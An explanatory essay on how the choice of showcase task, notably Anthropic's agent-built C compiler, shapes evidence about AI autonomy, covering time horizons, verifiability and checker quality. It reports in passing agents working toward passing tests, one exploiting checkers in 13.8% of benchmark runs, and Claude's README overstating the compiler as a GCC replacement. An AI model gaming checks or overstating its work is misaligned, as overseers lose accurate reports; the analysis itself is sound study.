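# What showcase projects prove about AI autonomy: how the choice of task shapes the evidence

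## What is a demonstration of AI autonomy, and what makes a task favourable to it?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts in repeated steps, using tools such as a computer's command line, until it stops or someone stops it. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent repairing a program opens the files, changes some lines, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps for days. AI developers and researchers show how much agents can do this way by giving them one very large job and publishing the outcome. Two of the best-known cases date from early 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had them write a web browser.

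A demonstration project is one large task that people give to AI agents and make public to show what agents can do with little human help. The task they choose is the showcase task. The choice matters because readers want to know how an agent would handle their own work. Few of them need another C compiler, for example, so building one is evidence about their work only to the extent that it resembles other software work.

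"Little human help" refers to interventions, meaning any human acts during a run that help, correct or redirect the agent. Work that people do beforehand does not count, although the result may depend heavily on it, especially on the harness. The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that starts agents, gives them tools and tests, and keeps them running. Any result therefore reflects both the model and the harness. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, prints the core of a simple harness, a loop of a few lines that starts a new Claude session with the same written instructions each time the last one ends. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes Cursor's more complex harness, in which planning agents create tasks, worker agents carry them out, and a judge agent decides at the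 end of each cycle whether to continue.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

The more usual way to test an AI model is a benchmark, a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, one of its examples, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the right one. Benchmarks for agents instead use jobs such as fixing a bug. The agent usually works in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and a test suite (a collection of automatic checks that a program passes or fails) scores its work.

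One benchmark figure comes up constantly in arguments about autonomy: the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, where Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first proposed it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which the organisation posts its measurements, sets out the procedure. For most tasks, human experts make attempts against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then makes six independent runs at each task. Finally METR fits a curve for the probability p that the agent succeeds at a task which takes a human t minutes:

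p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t))

Here a and b are the values that best fit the curve to that agent's record. The 50% horizon is the t at which p equals one half, which is e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/b). If b were 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon at 50% would have a one-hour horizon at 80%.

The hours in a four-hour time horizon describe how hard a task is, not how long an agent works alone. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over all work below four hours, because some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more (METR, 2026). The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that the difficulty of a task for AI barely changes between two and thirty minutes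 of human time. Growth from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR in November, adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Demonstration projects had been exceeding the 16-hour limit for most of the year. Lin was interested in projects that take human teams months, and for projects of that length a single public run has often been the best evidence available.

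### One success and a success rate

A single successful run can show that agents are able to do a task, but it is only weak evidence of how often they would succeed. If an agent's true probability of finishing the task is p, one success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any p above 5%. Reporting only successful projects weakens the evidence further. If p is 10% and a developer attempts ten such projects, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A report on that project alone would look the same as one from a developer whose agent succeeds every time.

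An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. METR gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its middling success rate therefore came largely from differences between tasks, and much less from luck on each one. Anyone who knew which tasks the agent always completed could have staged a faultless demonstration repeatedly. Repeating a demonstration therefore guards against luck but doesn't correct for the choice of task.

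There are still good reasons to run single demonstrations. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that nobody can repeat a $20,000 project hundreds of times. They also argue that the best case is worth knowing, since what an agent can do today under favourable conditions may soon be common, and institutions need warning. But they concede that one success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go when the probability of success is low. Where the budget allows, they want developers to also report a success rate per dollar, or the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k).

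### Open-world evaluations and construct validity

An open-world evaluation is a test on one or a few long, real tasks, which evaluators judge largely by reading what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues coined the term for a family of experiments that includes the compiler and the browser, and they offer five loose criteria for membership:

- Openness: the agent works in a real setting with live users, services or platforms, outside any sandbox.
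- Complexity and duration: the task would take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on one another.
- Number of tasks: there is one task, or a handful, so that people can inspect each closely.
- Human intervention: people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- Method of evaluation: the evaluators rely mainly on a close reading of the agent's logs, and less on a single score.

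No single criterion is decisive. They count the C compiler, even though the agents worked in a sandbox, because it was a single long task with human intervention and a qualitative assessment. Their own first experiment involved more contact with the outside world, since an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review into the App Store.

They propose the category because benchmarks can mislead in both directions. People can train a model to do anything they can specify precisely enough to score automatically, so a high score may overstate what the model does elsewhere. A low score may come from an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out software. Yet none of the five criteria concerns how well the task suits an agent, so an open-world evaluation can run for weeks on a task that suits an agent as well as any benchmark task.

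That is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Bean and colleagues trace the idea to psychological testing, where researchers wanted tests for things like personality. Autonomy is a construct in this sense. Anyone can observe a compiler, a set of logs and a bill, but the ability to carry through large projects without help has to be inferred from them, and that inference may or may not be sound.

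Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on those questions would not reliably show how well it handles larger numbers. Nobody has cheated, but the features that made the questions practical to set also removed a difficulty. The same can happen on a larger scale with a showcase task.

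Validity also depends on the claim being tested. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin, the engineer behind the Cursor browser, says that the company never meant it for production use and wanted to observe how a harness with many agents behaves at scale. Building a browser is a sensible way to observe that, but showing that agents can build software people could depend on would take much more evidence.

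### Five properties of a favourable task

A task is favourable when it has features that help an agent and that much other work lacks. It can still be difficult, as writing a compiler is even for an expert. Five of these features recur in showcase tasks.

A greenfield project is software written from scratch, such as a new compiler, with no existing code or users to accommodate. Lin also describes giving agents a task that was not greenfield, replacing the library that draws the interface in Cursor's own code editor, which people already use. METR observes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code. An agent has less to find out on a greenfield project because the project has no such history.

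Some tasks also come with a published specification of what the program must do. A JavaScript engine has one because the language has a formal standard, whereas a request like "Make our billing page less confusing" does not. Lin told Willison that a browser engine was the ideal choice because it was "extremely ambitious and complex but also well specified", and the project kept copies of the web standards next to the code, where agents could consult them.

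A task has a known end point if someone has decided in advance which finished product or test result will count as success. An example is "Compile a Linux kernel that boots" (the kernel is the core of the Linux operating system). "Keep this online shop profitable" has no known end point, because the work continues for as long as the shop does.

A task is easy to verify if an agent can check its result automatically and with little effort as it works. The agent may use a test suite or an oracle, which is a trusted program whose output shows the right answer. It can quickly check a file-compression program by compressing a file, unpacking it and comparing the result with the original. An agent can't test as it works whether the code will still be easy to change in two years. A task can also have an automatic check without a definite end point, or the reverse. An agent that is trying to make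 a program faster can time it after every change, but no timing shows that the work is finished. Publication in the App Store is a definite end point, but the agent has to wait for Apple's reviewers to decide on it.

Closeness to training data is how much a task resembles the code or text that the model learned from. Public repositories contain many to-do-list apps but nothing about the control software of a machine that one factory built for itself. The extreme case is contamination, where the training data includes a test's answers or the original program. Closeness to training data is the hardest property for outsiders to establish, because AI companies seldom publish what they train on.

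Showcase tasks tend to have several of these properties at once, which makes it difficult to say how much each contributes. But a task can have some of them without the others. For example, a compiler for a programming language invented last week, with a written standard and a thousand tests, would be greenfield, fully specified and easy to verify, with a clear end point, but it would be further from the training data than a C compiler.

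Real projects can also have some of these features without the others. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using agents to translate over 535,000 lines of it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. This was far from greenfield work, but the old code defined what the new code had to do, and a test suite that did not depend on either language could check it. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, agents rebuild a program without its source code. They don't need a published standard, because the original program's output determines what is correct. Some of the checks are held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works. The iPhone app was new code with almost no specification beyond the word "simple". The browser had written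 standards but no defined endpoint, and Lin thought it could supply new challenges for many years.

The properties come in degrees, and the entries on training data below are inferences from how much similar code is public.

| Project | Greenfield | Standard specification | Known end point | Automatic checks | Close to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Yes | Yes, for the C language | Yes, a Linux kernel that boots | Yes, test suites and an existing compiler as oracle | Very likely |
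| Cursor browser | Yes | Yes, the web standards | No | Partly, by comparing screenshots with reference images | Very likely |
| Bun rewrite | No | No, but the old code took its place | Yes, the existing test suite passes | Yes | Very likely, and the agents had the original code |
| MirrorCode | Yes | Not needed; the original's output decides | Yes, an exact match on every test | Yes, apart from the held-out tests | Likely; the originals are open source |
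| iOS app | Yes | No | Yes, publication in the App Store | For the code only; Apple's reviewers decide on publication | Likely for the code, less so for the review process |

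## What did the agents do in the C compiler project, and what did people do?

The C compiler has all five properties of a favourable task. Outsiders can also examine it more closely than most demonstration projects, because Anthropic released the source code with its full history of changes.

A C program is human-readable text that must be translated into the numeric codes a processor runs. The manual of GCC, the standard free C compiler on Linux, divides this translation into four stages: preprocessing, compilation proper, assembly and linking. Preprocessing pastes in shared declarations and expands abbreviations. Compilation proper turns the C into assembly language, where each line stands for roughly one processor instruction, such as adding two numbers. An assembler converts those lines into numeric codes and stores them in an object file. A large program has thousands of source files,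 each with its own object file, so a linker joins the object files into one program and fills in the addresses where code in one file can find functions in another. People often use "the compiler" to mean all four stages.

### The task and the result

Carlini asked for an optimising compiler, written in Rust, that could replace GCC, compile the Linux kernel and produce code for several processor families. Carlini also made some of the design decisions. For instance, the compiler had to translate C into an intermediate representation before producing assembly. In this representation, each variable receives a value only once, which makes it easy to see where every value comes from and lets the compiler improve the program in several passes. Carlini gave no detail on how to build this. The agents had no internet access, and the compiler could use no outside code except Rust's standard library.

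Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the C compiler for two weeks and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler could build a Linux 6.9 kernel that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled the databases PostgreSQL, SQLite and Redis, the video software FFmpeg and the game *Doom*. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's own "torture" tests.

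The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of computing at Anthropic's list prices, or about $10 a session and 20 cents for each line of the finished compiler. They read 2 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and wrote 140 million. A line of code is perhaps ten tokens long, so only about a hundredth of what the agents wrote can have ended up in the compiler, and the rest must have been reasoning, commands, notes and code that they later replaced. Carlini says the bill is a fraction of what it would have cost to write the compiler single-handed, let alone with a team. The bill excludes Carlini's own working time, which the article doesn't report.

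### The harness

Carlini's harness runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an endless loop with permission checks switched off. Each session's instructions describe the problem and tell Claude to break it into small pieces, keep track of the current piece, decide what to do next and continue until the result is perfect. Programmers call this technique a "Ralph" loop, after a character in *The Simpsons*. Its inventor, Geoffrey Huntley, discusses it in Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*. Carlini saw a loop stop once, when an agent accidentally shut down the program running it.

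To let sixteen loops share one project, Carlini relied on git, the version-control system that most programmers use to combine their changes. A session went as follows:

1. The agent starts in a fresh container, a sealed-off environment on the computer, and makes its own copy of the shared code.
2. It claims a task by adding a small text file to a folder called "current_tasks". A file named "parse_if_statement.txt", for example, tells the others that someone is working on if-statements. If two agents claim the same task, git rejects the second claim and that agent has to pick another.
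3. It does the work, fetches whatever the other agents have changed in the meantime and merges the two versions. The versions often conflicted, and the agents sorted this out themselves.
4. It uploads the result and deletes the text file, which frees the task.
5. The session ends, and the loop starts a new one in a new container.

Carlini let each agent choose its own work, with no agent in charge, whereas Cursor's harness had planners and a judge. Carlini's agents could communicate only through the shared files. Most of the time they picked whatever problem seemed most obvious. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

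These notes mattered because each session began with no memory of earlier ones. If all sixteen agents ran around the clock for two weeks, the average session lasted under three hours. The project is therefore evidence that many short sessions can produce a large program when agents can use the code, notes and tests to continue earlier work. It is much weaker evidence that a single agent can keep track of a plan for two weeks.

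Carlini also gave some agents special jobs. One merged duplicate code, since language models often write a function that already exists elsewhere. Another made the compiler run faster, and a third worked on the speed of the programs it compiled. A fourth criticised the design as an experienced Rust programmer might and restructured the code accordingly. A fifth maintained the documentation.

### Tests and test output

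Carlini worked mostly on the agents' environment. Carlini found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler and checked the results, and watched for the agents' mistakes so as to write tests that would catch them. Carlini thought the tests had to be nearly perfect because an agent would otherwise solve the wrong problem.

Carlini also designed the test output to suit a language model. Everything an agent reads takes up room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. A test run therefore printed a few lines at most and put the details in a log file. Each error appeared on one line beginning with the word ERROR, so an agent could find it with a simple search. The harness also calculated summary statistics in advance.

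Claude also can't tell how much time is passing and may spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from one run to the next, so the agent could tell whether its latest change had broken something. The samples differed between agents and together covered all the tests.

Near the end of the project, the agents began to break existing functions almost every time they added a new one. In response, Carlini added a continuous integration pipeline, which runs the tests on every proposed change, and enforced the rules more strictly so that new code could not break existing code.

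### How GCC got the agents past the Linux kernel

Running sixteen agents at once is useful only if each has a separate task. At first, each agent could take a different failing test, because the test suites contained hundreds of independent tests. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile.

The kernel was different because it is a single program that either works or doesn't. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it in its own way and overwrote the others' fixes, so fifteen of the sixteen agents added nothing.

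Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. A new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. This is possible because a linker can join object files from different compilers. If the mixed kernel worked, Claude's compiler had compiled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the harness could switch some of those files to GCC and try again until it located the fault.

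Suppose that a kernel has only twelve files and that Claude's compiler mistranslates files 4 and 11. A kernel compiled entirely by Claude's compiler fails, and all the agents see the same failure. With the new method, three agents might see the following:

| Agent | Files compiled by Claude's compiler | Files compiled by GCC | Does the kernel work? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 7, 8 | The other eight | No | The fault is in 3, 4, 7 or 8 |
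| A | 4, 8 | The other ten | No | The fault is in 4 or 8 |
| A | 4 | The other eleven | No | The fault is in 4 |
| B | 1, 5, 10, 11 | The other eight | No | The fault is in 1, 5, 10 or 11 |
| B | 1, 5 | The other ten | Yes | The fault is in 10 or 11 |
| B | 10 | The other eleven | Yes | The fault is in 11 |
| C | 2, 6, 9, 12 | The other eight | Yes | No fault in these four |

Agent A now studies file 4 to find which piece of C the compiler gets wrong, then fixes the compiler, while agent B does the same for file 11. If each build halves the number of suspect files, finding one bad file among a thousand takes only about ten builds.

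The table assumes that each fault lies in a single file, but some pairs of kernel files worked separately and failed only together. This could happen if each used a little too much memory. The project needed delta debugging to find these pairs, a method that systematically shrinks a failing combination of files to the smallest one that still fails.

GCC could serve as a comparison only because it already did correctly what the agents were trying to do. A team building a new kind of program has no such reference.

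### How much did people intervene?

Carlini describes the agents as working without active human intervention. The only human-written paragraph in the README, the introductory page of Anthropic's code repository *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, gives a more precise account. A human wrote test cases for Claude to pass but never debugged alongside it or commented on the quality of its code. Claude wrote everything else in the repository, including the documentation.

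Nobody corrected the compiler by hand, but Carlini intervened several times during the run. He added new tests, a continuous integration pipeline and a comparison with GCC, each in response to something that had gone wrong. A user on X, quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost*, objected that an engineer had to "constantly redesign tests" and find a way out when all sixteen agents were stuck. "Constantly" may be too strong, since Carlini doesn't give a count, but the objection otherwise fits his own article. The news report *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* also calls the human help "babysitting", but it gives the project credit on the grounds that a year earlier no language model could have come close, even with the same help and unlimited money.

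The GCC comparison is the most important of these interventions. Carlini had to notice that the agents were not making progress, recognize that the cause was how the work was divided rather than a particular bug, and invent a different way to divide it. In a human team, this would be a lead engineer's job. The agents might have found the same solution eventually, but the project doesn't show whether they could, because Carlini intervened.

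The written instructions are harder to assess because Anthropic did not publish them, as Shape of Code's *investigating an llm generated c compiler* (2026) points out. Its author guesses that people gave Claude a detailed specification of how the compiler's phases should connect, which would be a much larger human contribution than Carlini describes. The only direct evidence is Carlini's statement that the instructions left out such detail.

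### The limits that Carlini stated

When Carlini published the results, the compiler's assembler and linker were still unfinished and buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video. The compiler handled many projects but not all, and Carlini wrote that it could not yet replace a real compiler. Even with every optimisation on, it produced less efficient code than GCC does with every optimisation off. Carlini thought the compiler's own Rust code was reasonable but far below an expert's standard.

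The agents never got their compiler to handle one part of the Linux kernel without help. An x86 processor starts in a 16-bit mode inherited from the first PCs, so the kernel's opening instructions have to be 16-bit code. Linux limits this code to 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler could produce a correct version, but it took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler called GCC instead, which Carlini describes by saying that Claude "simply cheats here". ARM and RISC-V processors don't have this starting mode, and the compiler didn't need GCC for them.

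Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

Claude kept adding to the compiler after the announcement. In the README, Claude reports that the compiler now uses its own assembler and linker by default, that GCC is optional even for the 16-bit code, that PostgreSQL passes all 237 of its regression tests, and that more than 150 other projects compile. But a person warns in the paragraph above Claude's account that the documentation may be false, that nobody has validated the code, and that people should not use it. Claude also calls the compiler a drop-in replacement for GCC, which Carlini had said it was not.

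The README lists a fault that makes the claim doubtful. C programmers use the keyword "_Atomic" to mark a variable that several parts of a program may change at the same time. The compiler accepts the keyword but ignores it. If two parts of a program each add one to a shared counter, the total may go up by only one, and the programmer gets no warning. Once outsiders had the code, they looked into how common such silent errors are and how slowly the compiled programs run.

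### The same task for earlier models

Carlini intended the project as a stress test to find what language models can "just barely achieve" now, so that people can prepare for what models will do reliably later. Carlini had therefore given the compiler task to the whole Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but that compiler could not build any large real program. The Opus 4.6 compiler built the kernel.

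A repeated task is better evidence of progress than a single success, because the difficulty stays the same while the model changes. But the harness may have changed too. Carlini doesn't report whether the earlier models had the same budget, the same tests or sixteen agents working in parallel. The GCC comparison is a particular problem, because Opus 4.6 was stuck on the kernel until Carlini introduced that comparison. Opus 4.5 might have got further with the same help, so some of the improvement between the two models may be due to the harness.

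Agents have since taken on more demanding compiler work. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how one expert and a team of agents working in parallel took about six weeks to move the core of CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, from one proof-checking language to another. As in the earlier project, the expert mainly organised the work and left the technical solutions to the agents.

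### Lattner's review of the design

Chris Lattner started LLVM, the compiler framework that is GCC's main rival, and Clang, the C compiler that uses it. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) reviewed the code within two weeks of the announcement. Lattner considers a compiler a demanding test because all its parts must follow the same rules and one wrong step can silently break other people's programs, whereas most software can tolerate some bugs. Lattner called it a milestone that the agents had kept a whole system coherent, since earlier AI tools wrote single functions.

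The compiler had a classic basic structure from the first major commit, or recorded change. Its intermediate representation has instructions that any LLVM developer would recognise. Lattner takes this as a sign that Claude learned from the source code of LLVM and GCC, and he sees nothing wrong with that, having learned from GCC himself while building Clang. He found nothing new in the compiler, which resembled "a competent textbook implementation" that a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project.

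Lattner learned most from the mistakes, several of which suggested that the agents had worked towards passing tests and not towards a compiler that would handle any program. Lattner gives three examples:

- **Code generation.** The part that produces assembly is a "toy", and the optimiser reads the finished assembly text back in to improve it when it should be using the intermediate representation. By that stage the compiler has thrown away much of what it knew about the program. The README also lists fifteen optimisation passes that do use the intermediate representation, so the criticism probably applies to the final clean-up.
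- **Error handling.** The parser, which works out the grammatical structure of the C code, copes badly with mistakes in that code. It also gets some unusual cases wrong.
- **System headers.** Most C programs draw on headers, files of declarations that come with the operating system and are often messier than ordinary code. The compiler appeared not to read them. It had the items that its tests needed written directly into it.

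Lattner considered the headers the most serious problem, because a program that needs a declaration outside the built-in set will fail. This suggested that the compiler would not work well far beyond its tests, and the bug reports seemed to confirm this. The compiler may rely less on built-in declarations than Lattner thought, since the README lists the system's headers as a requirement.

The project's tests fit Lattner's explanation. According to the README, each integration test compiles a C program, runs it and compares the output and exit code with the expected ones. These tests can't measure whether error messages are helpful or the code generator is well organised. Lattner found the compiler weak in both areas, even though one agent was assigned to criticise the design.

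The tests didn't necessarily cause these flaws. People who write a first compiler take similar shortcuts, as Lattner's comparison with undergraduates implies, and often replace them later. The agents did later stop depending on GCC's assembler and linker, if the README is right. But it is easy to notice that an assembler is missing and to test whether a new one works, while no test in the project would have shown the agents that their code generator was badly organised.

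## Why do agents do so well when success can be checked automatically?

The agents in the compiler project could correct many of their own mistakes because a failing test showed them that something was wrong, and they could try again.

### The loop of attempt, test and repair

*AI Harness Engineering* (2026) divides one round of test and repair into five steps and illustrates them with a login form that should show an error when the user leaves the password empty:

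1. The agent reproduces the failure before it edits anything.
2. It works out which part of the program is at fault, in this case the code that checks what the user has typed.
3. It fixes that part and adds a test for empty passwords.
4. It checks the new behaviour along with everything that worked before. A correct password must still let the user in, and a wrong one must still produce the message "Invalid credentials."
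5. It reports its evidence and whatever it couldn't confirm.

The fourth step matters most in a large program, where a repair in one place easily breaks something elsewhere. In one run, an agent repaired the form but the full set of older tests timed out, so the paper classifies the run as an unverified success.

Most mistakes in such a loop only waste time. Version control keeps earlier versions of the code, so an agent can undo a bad change, whereas it could not take back an email sent to customers. But the agent has to learn of the mistake while it is still working. *LH-Bench* (2026) includes the task of turning a graphic design into a working web page. Whenever the agent previews the page, the harness checks for crashes, blank screens and broken links, then sends back a diagnosis and the next step.

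An agent also has to know what to check. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that had to compile the database SQLite with a tool that records which lines of a program run, and make it available from the command line. The agent did much of the work but failed the task because it overlooked one condition for success. The paper's harness first turns the instructions into an explicit list of conditions, including that the program is in the required place and that the command line can find it.

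### How good does the checker have to be?

Checking can make a large difference when a task has many steps. If an agent gets each of 1,000 steps right 99% of the time, its chance of a faultless result without any checks is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

With a perfect checker and three tries at each step, a step fails only if all three tries fail, which happens one time in a million. The chance of a faultless result rises to 0.999999^1000, or about 99.9%.

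Real checkers miss some errors. Let e be the chance that a try goes wrong and m the share of errors that the checker misses. If the agent retries until the checker accepts the result, the chance that a step ends up right is

(1 − e) / (1 − e + e·m)

With e at 1% and m at 10%, the chance of a faultless result is about 99.9% for each step, but only 36% for all 1,000. The last column of the table gives the number of steps at which the chance of a faultless result falls to one half, similar to a 50% time horizon but counted in steps.

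| Checker | Tries per step | Chance of 1,000 faultless steps | Steps at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.004% | 69 |
| Misses half of all errors | Unlimited | 0.6% | 138 |
| Misses one error in ten | Unlimited | 36% | 687 |
| Misses one error in a hundred | Unlimited | 90% | About 6,900 |
| Perfect | 3 | 99.9% | About 693,000 |

Extra tries do little for an agent whose checker misses one error in ten. Allowing unlimited tries instead of three raises its 36% success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the remaining errors are ones the checker has already accepted. With a perfect checker, even a much worse agent that gets every tenth step wrong succeeds 99.9% of the time if it has six tries at each step. The quality of the checker therefore matters far more than the number of retries, and a good checker can make up for much of an agent's weakness.

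All these figures assume that a second try at a step is as likely to succeed as the first, and that the checker is equally likely to miss any error. Neither is true in practice. METR found that GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. If even one step in a thousand is beyond an agent, no number of retries will finish the job. Carlini's agents had this problem with the 16-bit kernel code, which they never got under the size limit.

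The errors the checker misses also follow a pattern. An agent that misreads a task and then writes its own tests may put the same misreading into both its solution and the tests. *VeriHarness* (2026), which concerns AI checkers for long tasks, makes the related point that a checker comparing several attempts has to challenge even the answers that all of them agree on.

Some agents also try to exploit the checker or its environment, as happened in 13.8% of runs in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long tasks. A test suite that catches nearly all honest mistakes may catch far fewer deliberate shortcuts. In the agent's favour, a later test may expose an error that an earlier one missed, which the calculation leaves out.

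Developers can measure a checker's quality directly. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in running applications, includes a correct repair and several plausible wrong ones for each task. The checker has to accept the correct repair and reject the others. The share of wrong repairs it accepts would give a rough value for m, but only for the kinds of error the developers thought to include.

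### Easy checking helps in training and again at run time

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a Redwood Research article from April 2026 ("SWE" stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt argues that these tasks suit agents because an agent can write a test suite and then spend huge amounts of time improving its program against it. This works best when a good test suite is not too hard to write, running it takes few resources, and the agent can see from the results what needs fixing. The tests don't have to be right the first time, because several agents can write separate sets or one agent can keep improving its own.

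Easy checking helps both in training and at run time, which Greenblatt had previously overlooked. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can do this on an enormous scale if a program can score the attempts. According to Newsroom America, this has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Developers can also use automatic scores to compare training methods. At run time, the finished model uses checks to correct its own work.

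Greenblatt sorts tasks into three levels by how easily somebody can check them:

1. The agent can check its own work cheaply. An example is translating a program into another language when the old tests still apply.
2. Developers can score the result, but the agent can't easily check it while working. An example is a bug fix for which the developers keep the decisive tests hidden.
3. The result is hard for anyone to check, as with a choice of research direction.

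Performance seems to drop much more between levels 1 and 2 than between levels 2 and 3. Developers can use reinforcement learning on both of the first two levels, so most of the drop between them presumably occurs because the agent can no longer run the checks while it works. If Greenblatt is right about the sizes of the two drops, even a benchmark with a perfectly reliable automatic score can provide little evidence about how agents perform when they can run the checks themselves.

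### Why Greenblatt estimates a factor of 20

Greenblatt's main estimate covers software tasks that are easy to check and need few ideas that aren't already on the internet. He puts the 50% time horizon on these tasks at about 20 times the one on METR's suite, and thinks a factor well above 100 is plausible. He had expected a factor of about 4.

The starting point is itself uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the suite are long enough to narrow this down: METR (2026) counts 31 that take a person eight hours or more, out of 228. Taking 12 hours at face value, the three factors give the following horizons:

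| Factor | Horizon | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as Greenblatt expected | 48 hours | Just over one |
| 20, his estimate | 240 hours | Six |
| 100, which he finds plausible | 1,200 hours | Thirty |

Greenblatt also estimates the horizon directly, at between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026, which puts six weeks near the bottom of the range. The estimate assumes a well-designed harness and a budget roughly equal to what people would cost for the same work.

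Gaps this large exist between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. Greenblatt's gap is unusual because it is between two kinds of software task. Greenblatt thinks a better harness would narrow it somewhat, but that most of it reflects real limits on what the models can do with METR's tasks, which are harder to check and to improve step by step.

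The retry calculation suggests how checking alone could produce such a factor. A checker that catches 75% of errors multiplies the number of steps an agent can complete at a 50% success rate by about four, and one that catches 95% multiplies it by about twenty. Real tasks don't divide into equal, independent steps, so the match with Greenblatt's numbers is only an illustration. But the calculation shows that a moderate improvement in catching errors can greatly lengthen the horizon.

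Greenblatt goes further, arguing that an agent that could notice and repair all of its mistakes could finish tasks of any length. As agents approach that point, each doubling of the task length they can handle should be easier than the one before, and Greenblatt believes they are already at this stage on easily checked tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) had still concluded that large increases in reinforcement learning had not led to any very large jumps.

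The factor of 20 is Greenblatt's estimate, not a measurement. He bases it on demonstrations, including the C compiler, on then-unpublished results from METR and Epoch AI, and on his own trials. A 50% horizon describes success on tasks drawn at random, in this case from all the easily checked software that people might want, but these tasks weren't chosen that way.

### What happened in Greenblatt's own trials?

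Greenblatt built an agent harness and gave it two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 person-years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result came close to or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. Both had low-quality code.

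The results are striking, but the agents finished neither project. By the most generous estimate, they did 12 months' worth of a three-year job, or about a third of the work. Time horizons are based on finished tasks, so the trials are better evidence that agents can make useful progress for a long time than that they can complete projects of this size. Outsiders also can't check the results, because Greenblatt doesn't name the projects.

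People also helped. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, measures of progress and tools, though he reused much of it for other tasks. During the runs he had to remind the agents which measures mattered, push them to continue when they treated the work as finished, and ask them to tidy their code. The agents often made mistakes that would have been obvious to someone who barely knew the project, and Greenblatt expects that 15 minutes of human advice a day would help a lot. Poor choices did little lasting damage because the agents could keep improving the program.

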